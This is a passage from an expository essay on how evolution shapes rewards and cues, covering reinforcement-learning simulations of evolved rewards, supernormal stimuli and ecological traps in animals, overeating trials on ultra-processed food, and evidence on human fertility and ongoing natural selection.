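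Kanagawa and Doya ran the basic version five times. In every run, the weight on food became positive in almost all agents and usually exceeded 4. Since selection acted only through births and deaths, this is good evidence that a liking for food can evolve without anyone specifying it as a goal.

The weight on movement was less predictable. It became slightly negative in three runs, as expected if selection favoured saving energy, and strongly positive in the other two. An agent's most forceful movement has a value of about 113 in the formula, so if the weights on food and movement are equal and positive, a single step at full force earns slightly more reward than a piece of food. But that piece of food provides enough energy for only about 300 such steps.

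Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a liking for movement helps newborns, which haven't yet learned that food is rewarding and might otherwise stay still. The same liking could become a disadvantage once an agent knows how to find food. They didn't test this explanation, and genetic drift is another possible one. If selection had no effect on the sign of the weight, a split of three runs to two would be unsurprising. In a population of about 140, drift can easily outweigh a fitness advantage of much less than one per cent.

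The rewards that evolved depended on the food supply. The researchers varied the size of the space but kept food growing back at the same rate, with five runs for each size. In a smaller space, where food was easy to find, the weight on food rarely became large and the weight on movement showed no clear trend. In a larger space, the results resembled those of the basic version, with slightly lower weights on movement. When food always grew near the centre, almost nothing evolved. When the patch of food moved from corner to corner, the weight on movement was mostly negative in all five runs. Selection seems to shape a reward strongly only if agents with a poor reward do noticeably worse.

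Two more experiments each added a second kind of food, which the agents could tell apart from the first. In one, the new food gave only a fifth of the usual energy. Its reward weight was negative in some runs and positive in others, although eating it always brought a small gain. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a dislike of poor food may have helped agents concentrate on better food. In the other experiment, the new food was poisonous and reduced an agent's energy, yet its weight became positive in most runs. The weight on normal food was strongly positive in both experiments.

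Agents in these simulations could survive with a liking for poison because they got enough energy from normal food. The liking is therefore not evidence that poison was good for them, and biologists can't assume that every inherited liking has a hidden benefit.

### Agents that learn from copies of their genes

Abrantes and colleagues tried the opposite approach and rewarded agents for evolutionary success. At every step, an agent's reward was the number of living agents, including itself, each weighted by the share of genes it had in common with the agent being rewarded. An agent with two genetically identical living relatives, and no genes in common with any other agent, would get 3. When an agent died, it received a final reward for the copies of its genes that would remain, with later copies counted for less.

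Agents trained in this way first learned to attack every agent they met. They then became good enough at finding food to reproduce, and later learned to spare their relatives. Eventually, old agents that could no longer breed let younger relatives kill them and take half of their food. Families trained by an evolution strategy soon went extinct when they competed with these families.

The result doesn't show that a wish for descendants would have worked for animals too, because the simulation gave each agent a running count of its genes in the whole population, which no animal could observe. Agents also shared what they learned with others that carried the same genes, and kept it from one training episode to the next. A real animal has to start learning from scratch, as Kanagawa and Doya's newborns did. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is possible only in a simulation.

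### What do the simulations show about real animals?

Singh and colleagues define fitness in their experiments as eating, or not being hungry, so eating isn't a proxy for it. The proxies are water, box-opening and novelty. The researchers point out that they could have counted births instead of meals without changing the mathematics. But births are much rarer than meals, so their experiments probably underestimate the advantage of a proxy over a reward based on reproduction.

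In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, food is a proxy for reproductive success because it affects births and deaths only through energy. Agents could not evolve a wish for descendants because the reward formula had no term for it. The simulation therefore shows that a liking for food can evolve, but it does not show whether that liking would outcompete a wish for descendants. A direct test would include both in the formula and let selection set their weights.

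The researchers also decided which other rewards were possible. Sorg and Singh's groups included a reward for novelty because they expected exploration to help, and the search set only its strength. They set the rate at which boxes closed so that moving between two boxes would be better than waiting at one. Kanagawa and Doya chose how much energy the agents used so that populations would survive. When they doubled the energy used for movement, all ten test populations died out. These choices are reasonable for an experiment, but they mean that the exact weights are not evidence of how strongly a rat likes food.

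All these simulations fix the reward function at birth and let learning change only behaviour. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, suggest that patterns of brain activity may copy themselves, vary and compete during a single life, and that some of these patterns could act as reward functions. If so, what an animal finds rewarding could evolve within its lifetime as well as across generations. They acknowledge that the mechanism is hypothetical and report no simulation of it.

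The most convincing result comes from Sorg and colleagues, because they changed how far ahead the learner could plan and kept its world the same. A reward for something other than food was most useful to a bird that could plan a little, but not far enough to reach the worm. Real animals are surely in that position with respect to their descendants, since none can plan far enough ahead to work out how a meal will affect its number of grandchildren.

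## What happens when evolved cues stop predicting success?

Singh, Sorg and their colleagues tested each reward in the simulated environment they had chosen it for. But wild animals often live in a different environment from their ancestors, because people have built roads, cleared forests and lit up beaches.

Animals make many choices by responding to cues, which are things they can perceive that went along with good results in the past. Mayflies, for example, find water to lay their eggs in by looking for horizontally polarised light, which vibrates mostly from side to side. Smooth water reflects much more of this light than soil or leaves do.

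Suppose that light from water is 30% to 60% polarised and light from everything else is less than 10% polarised. One variant of mayfly flies to the surface with the most polarised light. Another flies to the surface whose polarisation is closest to 45%. Both find water every time and leave equal numbers of offspring, so selection favours neither, however many generations pass. Then someone builds a road that reflects 80% polarised light. The first variant now lays its eggs on the road and leaves fewer offspring, while the second still lays its eggs in water.

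### Tinbergen's gull chicks

A young herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks model heads with patches of different colours. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that his original data show more pecks at a black patch than at a red one, although textbooks often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red.

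Tinbergen later blamed his method because he had shown the red-patched model more often than the others and thought the chicks had lost interest in it. He therefore adjusted his figures, but he never ran the corrected experiment. According to Machteld (2013), a biologist who studied under Carel ten Cate, Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. Ten Cate found discrepancies between the sheets and the published accounts, and his students suggested repeating the work.

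When the researchers showed the red-patched model more often than the others, it again failed to draw the most pecks. When they showed all the models equally often, chicks pecked most at red, and the ranking of the other models stayed the same. Tinbergen had guessed this result correctly, but for decades his readers wrongly believed he had obtained it.

In 1950 Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a lifelike head. Biologists call the rod a supernormal stimulus, meaning an exaggerated or artificial stimulus that produces a stronger response than the natural one. Tinbergen also described oystercatchers, herring gulls and greylag geese that preferred oversized dummy eggs to their own.

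In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) tested the rod on a closely related gull. She also added each of the rod's features separately to an ordinary model head.

| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thinner bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a longer bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
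| Striped red rod | 20.9 |

The four separate features added about 11 pecks in total, close to the 10.5 that the rod gained by combining them. The chicks seemed to respond to each feature separately, not to how much the whole object looked like a gull. The effect is real, but its size varies a great deal between tests. In another of her experiments, the ordinary head received 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

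### Why preferences extend beyond the natural range

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that chicks liked the rod because they first see their parent's bill from below, which makes the red spot look long and thin. Ross-Smith tested this with a model that showed the bill from below, but chicks pecked at it about as often as at an ordinary model. The explanation also fails for black-headed gulls, because their chicks show a supernormal response even though the adults have no red spot.

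Some biologists think such preferences are by-products of how nervous systems work, while others think they come from another activity, such as feeding. Ross-Smith's chicks tended to choose food that was red, thin or striped, which supports the feeding explanation, but she couldn't rule out the by-product explanation.

Experiments on learning suggest how a by-product could arise. If a pigeon gets food for pecking at one colour and nothing for pecking at a similar one, it often responds most strongly to a third colour, which differs from the unrewarded colour even more than the rewarded one does. Psychologists call this peak shift.

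Suppose a bird learns to sit on eggs of size 10 but not on stones of size 8. Learning about eggs gives it an attraction of 10 to size 10, 9 to size 11 and 6 to size 12. Learning about stones lowers its attraction to size 10 by 2 and doesn't affect its attraction to larger sizes. Its total attraction is then 8 to size 10, 9 to size 11 and 6 to size 12, so the bird prefers an egg slightly larger than any it has seen.

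Gull chicks respond to the rod without training, but selection could produce a similar bias. If ancestral chicks often wasted pecks on dull objects and never met anything brighter than a bill, selection would have worked against responding to dull objects without limiting the response to brighter ones. The preference can still have an upper limit, since Ross-Smith's chicks responded best to rods about 3 to 4.5 mm thick and less to rods of 10 mm.

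The stimulus an animal normally encounters isn't always the one it responds to most, even among stimuli from its own species. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* (1964) reports that chicks pecked more at a red beak with a black tip, which adults have in winter, than at the plain red beak adults have in the breeding season. A parent with a plain red beak still gets enough pecks to feed its chick, so the mismatch probably does little harm.

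### What counts as an evolutionary trap?

An evolutionary trap occurs when a once reliable cue now leads an organism to a choice that lowers its fitness, even though a better choice is available. Biologists call it an ecological trap if the choice is about where to live or breed.

Researchers must measure both preference and fitness to show that a trap exists. Finding many animals in a bad place doesn't show that they prefer it, because stronger rivals may have forced them out of a better one. To test preference, researchers look at which places animals occupy first, or give them a free choice. They must then show that animals in the preferred place survive or reproduce less well than animals elsewhere. A trap is called severe if animals prefer the worse option, and equal-preference if they fail to distinguish it from the better one.

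A trap can form when a bad place becomes more attractive, when an attractive place becomes worse, or when both happen at once. In *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation of existing evidence* (2006), the ecologists Robertson and Hutto reported evidence of all three, although they knew of only a few solid examples.

### Indigo buntings at the forest's edge

The indigo bunting is a small North American songbird that nests in shrubs, often where forest meets open ground. Natural edges tend to be gradual, but people who clear land create sharper ones, where animals that eat eggs and chicks often hunt.

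In 2005 Aimee Weldon and Nick Haddad published an experiment that separated the effect of a clearing's edges from the effect of its size. They studied buntings in clearings of equal area, some of which were shaped to have 50% more edge than others. The buntings preferred the clearings with more edge, but pairs there raised significantly fewer young. This meets both requirements for a severe trap. Weldon and Haddad counted the young that left the nest, not how many later bred, but a pair whose chicks have been eaten has none left to breed.

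### Mayflies on the road

In 1998 György Kriska and colleagues described mayflies that mated above dry asphalt roads in Hungary and laid their eggs on the asphalt. When the researchers put test surfaces on the ground, the insects gathered over shiny black plastic and largely ignored white plastic and dull cloth. Shiny black plastic polarises light strongly, which suggests that the insects were responding to polarisation rather than to darkness or shine alone.

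A road can polarise light more strongly than water does. The degree of polarisation is

*d* = (*H* − *V*) / (*H* + *V*),

where *H* is the amount of light vibrating horizontally and *V* is the amount vibrating at right angles to it. Suppose the surface of a pond reflects 10 units of horizontal light. Light that comes back up from the pale bottom adds 5 units of each kind, so *d* is (15 − 5) / (15 + 5), or 50%. A smooth, dark road also reflects 10 horizontal units, but absorbs most of the remaining light and returns only 1 unit of each kind. Its *d* is (11 − 1) / (11 + 1), or 83%. By this measure the road looks more like water than the pond does.

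Eggs laid on a dry road die, so researchers can tell that laying there is the worse choice without following the offspring. To estimate how much the trap harms the whole population, they would still need to know how many females lay on the road and how many find the stream.

### Is taste still a good guide to food?

Some writers call sweet and fatty modern snacks supernormal stimuli. If taste and fullness still guided people well, people would eat roughly as many calories as they needed, whatever food they were offered.

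Kevin Hall and colleagues tested this in 2019 at the US National Institutes of Health. Ten men and ten women lived in a hospital ward for 28 days. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet, made mostly of industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals, and two weeks on an unprocessed diet, in random order. They could eat as much as they liked on both diets. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* adds that the two diets offered the same total calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and that participants rated them equally pleasant and familiar.

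*Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* reports that people ate 508 kcal more per day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. Almost all the extra energy came from carbohydrate (280 kcal) and fat (230 kcal), and protein intake hardly changed.

Researchers disagree about why people ate more energy on the ultra-processed diet. To match the diets, Hall's team had added fibre to the drinks served with the ultra-processed meals. *Ultra-Processed Foods and Metabolic Dysfunction* reports that, excluding drinks, the ultra-processed food had about 85% more energy per gram than the food in the other diet. People may have eaten more energy because each mouthful contained more.

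A later analysis of the same trial, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, complicates this explanation. The unprocessed meals people chose were 57% heavier than the ultra-processed ones but contained less energy (719 kcal against 830) because they included a lot of fruit and vegetables. These figures imply about 1.1 kcal per gram for the unprocessed meals and 2.0 for the ultra-processed ones. If people had eaten as much ultra-processed food by weight as unprocessed food, each ultra-processed meal would have contained about 1,300 kcal. They ate 830, so they did adjust to the richer food, but not enough to keep their energy intake the same.

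Another explanation is that people eat until they have had enough protein. Someone who needs 400 kcal of protein a day must eat 2,500 kcal in total if protein provides 16% of the energy, and about 3,080 kcal if it provides 13%. A trial published in 2025, *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, tested the effect of protein directly. For 54 hours at a time, 21 healthy young adults could eat as much as they wanted of one of two ultra-processed diets, with 30% or 13% protein. The meals were equally tasty and matched for calories, fat and fibre.

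People ate 196 kcal a day less on average on the high-protein diet than on the other diet, with wide differences between people. They still took in 18% more energy than they used, compared with 32% on the other diet. If they had eaten only to reach a fixed amount of protein, they would have eaten less than half as much on the high-protein diet as on the other. Protein therefore explains part of the overeating but not most of it.

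Texture may matter too, because soft food is quicker to eat. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for 14 days each, one of foods that people eat quickly and the other of foods that they eat slowly. Eating rate had a lasting effect on energy intake, which processing alone can't explain because both diets were ultra-processed.

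Other trials have had mixed results. In England, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* gave 55 overweight adults two diets based on official advice, each for eight weeks. They lost 2.1% of their body weight on minimally processed food and 1.1% on ultra-processed food. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* describes a trial of 43 men that found no significant difference in energy intake. However, that trial assigned the men to adequate or excess calories, so it is a weaker test of how much people choose to eat.

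*Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* criticises Hall's trial for comparing dishes, such as ravioli and baked cod, that differed in more than their processing. It also describes a Japanese trial in which people ate 814 kcal more a day on ultra-processed food, but that trial had only nine participants, who knew which diet they were getting.

Together these trials are good evidence that some modern diets lead people to eat more than they need, at least for a few weeks. They are weaker evidence that modern food is a supernormal stimulus, because Hall's participants ate more on one diet even though they rated its food no more pleasant than the other's. The overeating seems to depend at least as much on energy density, protein and eating speed as on taste.

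The trials also don't show that people are in an evolutionary trap, because none of the results above include how many children people had. Gaining a kilogram in two weeks might have helped an ancestor facing a hungry winter. Contraception is a more direct test of whether human desires still lead to descendants.

### When can learning help?

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) explains why animals often fail to learn their way out of a trap. To learn, an animal has to notice the cue, respond to it, experience the result and change its behaviour. A mayfly that lays all its eggs on a road has none left to lay elsewhere. A frog may lay its eggs in a pond that now dries up too early, but it leaves before the tadpoles die, so it has no reason to choose a deeper pond next time.

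Learning can even create a trap. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats because the discarded fish is easy to get, although it is poor food for their chicks. The immediate reward reinforces the habit, and to break it the gannets would have to learn to avoid something that still seems rewarding.

Animals have a better chance of learning from a mistake when it is unpleasant but not fatal. In Australia, northern quolls, small marsupial predators, often die after attacking poisonous cane toads, which people introduced in 1935. In 2010 Stephanie O'Donnell and colleagues fed captive quolls small dead toads containing a chemical that causes nausea. After release, these quolls were less likely to attack toads and survived longer than untrained ones. The training used the quolls' existing ability to connect illness with a recent meal, and allowed them to survive their first mistake.

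### When can further selection help?

If animals can't learn, a population may still adapt through selection, provided some individuals already respond differently to the cue. In 2006 Ben Phillips and Richard Shine compared Australian black snakes from places with and without cane toads. Snakes from places with toads were less willing to eat them and more resistant to their poison. The researchers couldn't teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toads, and repeated small doses of poison didn't make them more resistant. This suggests that both changes had evolved in fewer than 23 snake generations.

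Such a population has to survive long enough for the better variant to spread. Suppose 990 of 1,000 animals prefer the trap and leave 0.6 offspring each, while the other 10 avoid it and leave 1.2. The population falls to about 60 by the eighth generation, when most of its members avoid the trap, and passes 1,000 again in the 26th generation. But a population that started with only 50 animals might have contained no avoiders.

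*Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015) used computer models of connected populations and found that traps did the most harm when they made up much of the habitat, were very attractive and greatly reduced fitness.

People can also remove a trap by changing the cue. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) argue that conservationists first need to identify the misleading cue and how the animals perceive it. Solar panels, for example, attract some aquatic insects in the same way asphalt does. Researchers have found that white lines across a panel make it much less attractive to them, although it looks little different to a person.

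### How common are evolutionary traps?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how common traps are. *When good animals love bad habitats* (2004) judged the evidence largely anecdotal and noted that almost all the field studies were of birds. Biologists have since reported many more cases, but *Ecological traps* (2016), a systematic review, says most research has covered a few patches of habitat that are close together. That makes it hard to tell whether a trap affects a whole population. *Empirical evidence for ecological traps* attributes the lack of evidence partly to poor measures of preference and individual fitness.

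Researchers have also looked much harder for traps in some places than in others. Swearer, Morris and colleagues found that few studies had tried to identify traps in the sea, so the small number of known marine cases is weak evidence of how rare they are. Published studies mostly describe severe traps, perhaps because an animal that prefers the worse option is more striking than one that can't tell the difference.

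The published list of traps is too short because it omits those that nobody has looked for. But biologists tend to look where a population is already declining or a behaviour is already strange, so traps seem more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 species each face a new environment and 20 of them fall into traps. If researchers study 30 species, including 15 of those 20, half of the published cases will be traps, although only 2% of the 1,000 species are trapped.

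Cases where evolved cues still work in new conditions get less attention than failures. Australian bush rats respond more strongly to a new predator if it is closely related to one they already know, so an old cue can protect them from a danger their ancestors never met. Many animals also respond sensibly to new foods and habitats the first time they encounter them.

A cue that is expected to mislead an organism may not do so. Biologists have often described the begging calls of cuckoo chicks as supernormal stimuli that make other birds work harder to feed the chicks. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* tested this by playing the calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts. The parents didn't bring more food. Males brought less, and females also brought less when the calls came from cuckoos raised by a species that cuckoos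 use more often.

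## Do human desires still lead to more descendants?

Biologists know far more about people's descendants than about those of wild birds, because clergy and governments have recorded births, marriages and deaths for centuries. These records let biologists test whether inherited desires still lead to descendants now that contraception lets people have sex without having children.

### Two views of human behaviour

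The anthropologist Donald Symons argued that people act on inherited motives, such as the desire for food, sex and status, which raised their ancestors' fitness. He pointed out that if men wanted descendants above all else, they would compete fiercely to donate to sperm banks. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, described organisms as adaptation executers rather than fitness maximisers. On this view, people's motives keep working the same way when conditions change, even if people then have fewer children.

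Human behavioural ecologists study how people adjust to local conditions, and expect those adjustments to generally raise fitness. Mace explains in *When not to have another baby* that researchers could in theory calculate the timing of births that maximises fitness in a given environment. Having as many births as possible rarely maximises fitness, because parents have to feed and protect the children they already have. According to *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, !Kung mothers in the Kalahari Desert carry their children until a later age where there are many predators, and so delay their next pregnancy.

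The two views overlap, since even flexible behaviour depends on inherited motives, but they make different predictions about new conditions. If people simply carry out old motives, the number of descendants could rise or fall when a society becomes rich. If people still adjust in ways that raise fitness, those with more resources should have more descendants, and choosing a small family should give parents more descendants in later generations. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* reports that behavioural ecologists have generally assumed that people in industrial countries don't maximise fitness, which may be one reason they have studied these populations less.

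### Falling birth rates and contraception

The United Nations puts the world's fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population with low child mortality needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without migration. Of the 237 countries and areas the UN tracks, 131 are below that level, and about 68% of the world's people live in them, according to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026).

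The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in August 2026 that global fertility had probably fallen below replacement that year, according to the news report *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*.

About 85 in 100 sexually active young couples conceive within a year without contraception, compared with fewer than one in 100 using a contraceptive implant. Among human ancestors, a desire for sex was enough to produce pregnancies, and an attachment to babies helped to keep the children alive. There was therefore little selection for a strong wish to have a particular number of children. A couple who use an implant can satisfy their desire for sex without having a baby to become attached to.

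Contraception explains how people avoid having children, but not why they want to. In France, birth rates began to fall long before the pill, when couples had to rely mainly on withdrawal and abstinence. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several evolutionary explanations for falling fertility, including the separation of sex from reproduction.

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan suggests that people evolved to seek wealth and status, and to have fewer children when children got in the way, because wealth and status used to improve their children's chances of surviving and reproducing. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost unlimited time and money on a child's education. Nearly all children now survive without this investment, but parents still respond to the possible gain in status. On Kaplan's account, people adjust flexibly to costs and benefits, but they measure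 the benefits by wealth and status, which have become a less reliable proxy for reproductive success.

### Three claims about low fertility

Writers who use low fertility as an example, including in arguments about AI, often combine three claims that need different evidence.

Most people don't consciously pursue fitness. They don't choose a meal or a career by estimating its effect on their number of grandchildren. Spiders don't consciously pursue fitness either, and we can't infer from this how many descendants a person's or a spider's behaviour produces.

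Another claim is that people's behaviour doesn't maximise fitness. To test this, researchers need to compare the number of descendants left by people who behave differently, preferably over several generations. A small family isn't enough evidence, because its children might have unusually many children of their own.

The third claim, that the species is failing to reproduce, isn't yet true. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. If fertility then settled at 1.6 births per woman, below the 2.1 needed for replacement, each generation would be about 76% as large as the one before. Ten billion people would become about 660 million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years, though nobody can forecast birth rates that far ahead.

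Population size is also weak evidence about whether individuals maximise fitness, because fitness is relative. A couple with three children in a shrinking population may have much higher fitness than their rivals, while everyone in a fast-growing population may be having fewer children than they could.

### Do smaller families have more descendants later?

In 1947 the ornithologist David Lack proposed that birds evolve to lay the number of eggs that gives them the most surviving young. The same reasoning might apply to people. If parents of eight children have so little food for them that each child goes on to have only one child, the parents have eight grandchildren. Parents of four children who go on to have an average of 2.5 each have ten grandchildren.

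*When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) looked for this trade-off in Finnish church records of 437 women born between 1709 and 1815, their 2,888 children and their 6,470 grandchildren. Famine and infectious disease were common, and on average fewer than half of a woman's children lived to have children of their own.

| Average per woman | Landless families | Landowning families |
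|---|---|---|
| Births | 5.90 | 7.53 |
| Children who went on to have children | 2.66 | 3.56 |
| Grandchildren | 12.25 | 18.15 |

Each extra birth reduced the number of grandchildren per birth by about 0.12 in landless families but hardly changed it in landowning families. Children from large families were less likely to survive and reproduce in both groups, but in landowning families those who did reproduce had more children.

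Despite the trade-off, more births usually meant more grandchildren, even in the landless families. Suppose a woman with six births had two grandchildren per birth, 12 in total. At eight births the rate falls to 1.76, for a total of 14.1, and at ten it falls to 1.52, for a total of 15.2. On these figures, each extra birth adds fewer grandchildren, but the total keeps rising until about 11 births. Gillespie and colleagues also cite a study of Kipsigis farmers and herders in Kenya, where women with more than six or seven children alive at age five gained fewer grandchildren from each one. The effect was strongest in the poorest families.

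If a couple has two children instead of four, each child must leave twice as many descendants for the couple to end up with the same number. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested whether children from smaller families make up the difference in this way. They traced 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used official registers to find all their descendants born by the end of 2009.

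Some of those descendants were still young, so the researchers estimated how many more children each would have. They multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the original person and added up the results. For example, a young grandchild who was expected to have two more children would contribute 2 × 0.25, or 0.5. This measure resembles Fisher's reproductive value because it counts the births still to come.

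Small families did help the next generation socially. People from families of one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher than people from families of seven or more, and were much more likely to go to university. The benefits were greatest in families that already had high status. Some lasted as far as the great-grandchildren, although they were smaller by then. The parents' family size explained 2.0% of the variation in education among their children and only 0.3% among their great-grandchildren.

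These advantages didn't produce more descendants. The original 13,672 people had an average of 1.7 children each, and their estimated fitness rose almost in a straight line with the number of children they had, even in the largest families. The correlation was 0.84, but some correlation was inevitable because people with no children can't have grandchildren. The nearly straight line is better evidence, because fitness should have levelled off in larger families if the benefits of a small family led to more descendants.

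People who grew up in families of seven or more children also had an estimated fitness 0.12 standard deviations higher than those from families of one or two, despite higher mortality. Parents of large families therefore tended to have slightly more descendants per child, as well as more children.

The study is strong evidence against the idea that small families led to more descendants in twentieth-century Sweden. However, healthier or happier couples may have had more children, so the results don't show what would have happened if a particular couple had chosen to have another. Sweden also had a generous welfare state and no famine in those years, so if inherited wealth saves a family only in a rare disaster, these records wouldn't show the benefit. Small families could still lead to more descendants in this way, but showing that would require evidence that such disasters are common enough,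 and that wealth protects people well enough, to make up for many generations of smaller families.

### Wealth, status and number of children

If people use their resources in ways that raise fitness, the rich should have more children. In many traditional societies, men with more wealth or status did. In 1986, Daniel Vining challenged evolutionary biologists by pointing out that high-status families in modern societies didn't have more children, despite their greater resources (Liu and Lummaa, 2013). Later research suggests the pattern depends on sex.

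Among men, higher status still often goes with more children. In the Uppsala study, people born to higher-status parents had more children, and the effect was stronger in men because many low-status men had none. But the parents' status had no effect on how many children their grandchildren had, and the great-grandchildren of higher-status parents had fewer children by 2009, mainly because higher-status families had children later.

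*Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* describes Swedish records for men born between 1951 and 1967. Men who scored higher on cognitive tests at conscription had more children over their lives. Higher scores tend to go with higher earnings, though they aren't a direct measure of wealth.

Among women, however, higher socioeconomic position often goes with fewer children. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* studied Chilean women past childbearing age, who had 2.7 children on average, and found that those of higher position had fewer.

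One reason may be that mothers usually give up more paid work than fathers do. Economists have a simple model of this choice, which Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, use to explain their genetic results:

*U* = *u*(*Y*) + *aN*, where *Y* = (1 − *bN*)*W*

Here *N* is the number of children, *W* is the wage, *b* is the share of working time that each child takes, *Y* is the income left over, and *a* is how much the parent values each child. A higher wage makes children easier to afford, but the parent also loses more income for each hour spent on them.

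Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable to the parent as income rises. Suppose each child takes a tenth of a parent's working time and the parent would choose three children. After a 20% pay rise, the parent would choose 1.6 on average if *u* is proportional to the square root of income. If *u* is logarithmic, the two effects cancel and the parent still chooses three. If *u* is −1/*Y*, the value of extra income falls even faster and the parent chooses 3.6. Fathers who give up little working time lose less income by having children, so a pay rise should affect them mainly by making children affordable. Higher pay may also help them find a partner.

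Studies that compare income with number of children can't easily separate cause from effect. A woman may have fewer children because her career is going well, or her career may go well because she has fewer children. Even so, Vining's challenge is more convincing for women than for men. It is too sweeping for men because their pursuit of status still seems to be linked to reproduction in some countries, mostly because it affects whether they have children at all.

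### Is natural selection still acting?

Medicine and contraception have not ended human evolution. Selection needs only heritable differences that affect how many children people have, and low mortality doesn't remove these. In a population where almost every child survives, one person may still have four children and another none.

Genes are partly responsible for such differences. *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (2023) used data from 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 regions of the genome associated with the number of children people had or whether they had any. Some of these regions are also involved in the timing of puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis and the age at menopause.

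Selection can also change traits that have no obvious connection with fertility. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 British people of European descent. Each score adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait such as education or height. They then compared the scores of older participants with their number of children. If a score is measured in standard deviations and the number of children is divided by the average, the slope of children on score is the selection term in the Price equation. A slope of −0.02, for example, means that the average score should fall by 0.02 standard deviations in a generation.

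Scores that predicted higher earnings, more education and better health went with fewer children. After the researchers adjusted for who volunteers for such studies, 23 of the 33 relationships were statistically significant. The relationships were small and concentrated among people with low incomes, little education or no live-in partner. This fits the economic model if the cost of time matters more to poorer people and single parents.

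*Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that women who had their first child earlier had more children overall. Among women with only primary education, the selection gradient was −0.30, which means that having a first child one standard deviation later was associated with a reduction in the number of children of about 30% of the average. Selection was generally weakest among the most educated parents, although in men the link with age at first birth hardly varied with education.

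Some genetic variants that selection favours may be harmful later in life. *Genetic trade-offs in fertility and longevity explain the maintenance of disease-associated alleles* (Brigos-Barril, Vasallo and colleagues, 2026) compared people at high genetic risk of a disease who developed it with those who didn't. For most diseases, the people who developed the disease had more children, but for diseases that begin early in life they had fewer. The results fit George Williams's theory that selection can favour mutations that help an organism when it is young but harm it when it is old.

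### Genes, families and culture

A link between a polygenic score and number of children doesn't prove that the genes in the score affect fertility, because children get their upbringing as well as their genes from their parents. In the British data, people with more siblings tended to have slightly more children (a correlation of 0.1). This is further evidence against a trade-off between children and grandchildren, but people could also learn to want a large family by growing up in one. Religion and class can have similar effects.

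Researchers can partly separate genes from upbringing by studying the genetic variants that parents carry but don't pass on, which can't directly affect the child's own biology. In an Icelandic study described in *Intergenerational effects of parental educational attainment on parenting and childhood educational outcomes*, the association between scores based on these variants and the child's education was 30% as strong as the association for the child's own score. *Social Background Effects on Educational Outcomes* cites an international analysis in which these indirect effects were about half as large as the direct ones. The paper adds that parents' behaviour can't easily explain the indirect effects, which may instead reflect social patterns outside the immediate family, such as who has children with whom.

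Differences in ancestry can also produce false genetic associations. If two regions differ slightly in their gene frequencies and one has better schools, variants that are more common there will seem to increase education even if they have no effect on it. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* warns that this problem is especially serious for education and social status.

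Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui reply that selection depends on correlation rather than cause. If people who carry a variant have fewer children for any reason, the variant becomes less common. This is a good answer about gene frequencies, but it doesn't show that education or health will change. A variant that only appears to increase education, because it is common among people who live near good schools, could disappear without making anyone less educated.

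### How long would a genetic response take?

Average scores in the British data rose or fell by about 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births. At that rate, a shift of one standard deviation would take about 600 years. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui caution that emigration and the choice of volunteers could have caused some of the change, and that more accurate scores might give different results.

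Fertility might evolve faster, because people with more children automatically contribute more to the next generation. Suppose the average number of children is 1.6 and the variance is also 1.6. The average child then grows up in a family of 2.6 children, one more than the average adult has, because large families contain more of the children. If genes that have additive effects account for 5% of the variation in family size, selection should raise the average by 0.05 × 1, or 0.05 children per generation. At that rate, a rise from 1.6 to 2.1 would take ten generations, or about 300 years. If genes account for 20% of the variation, it would take two or three generations.

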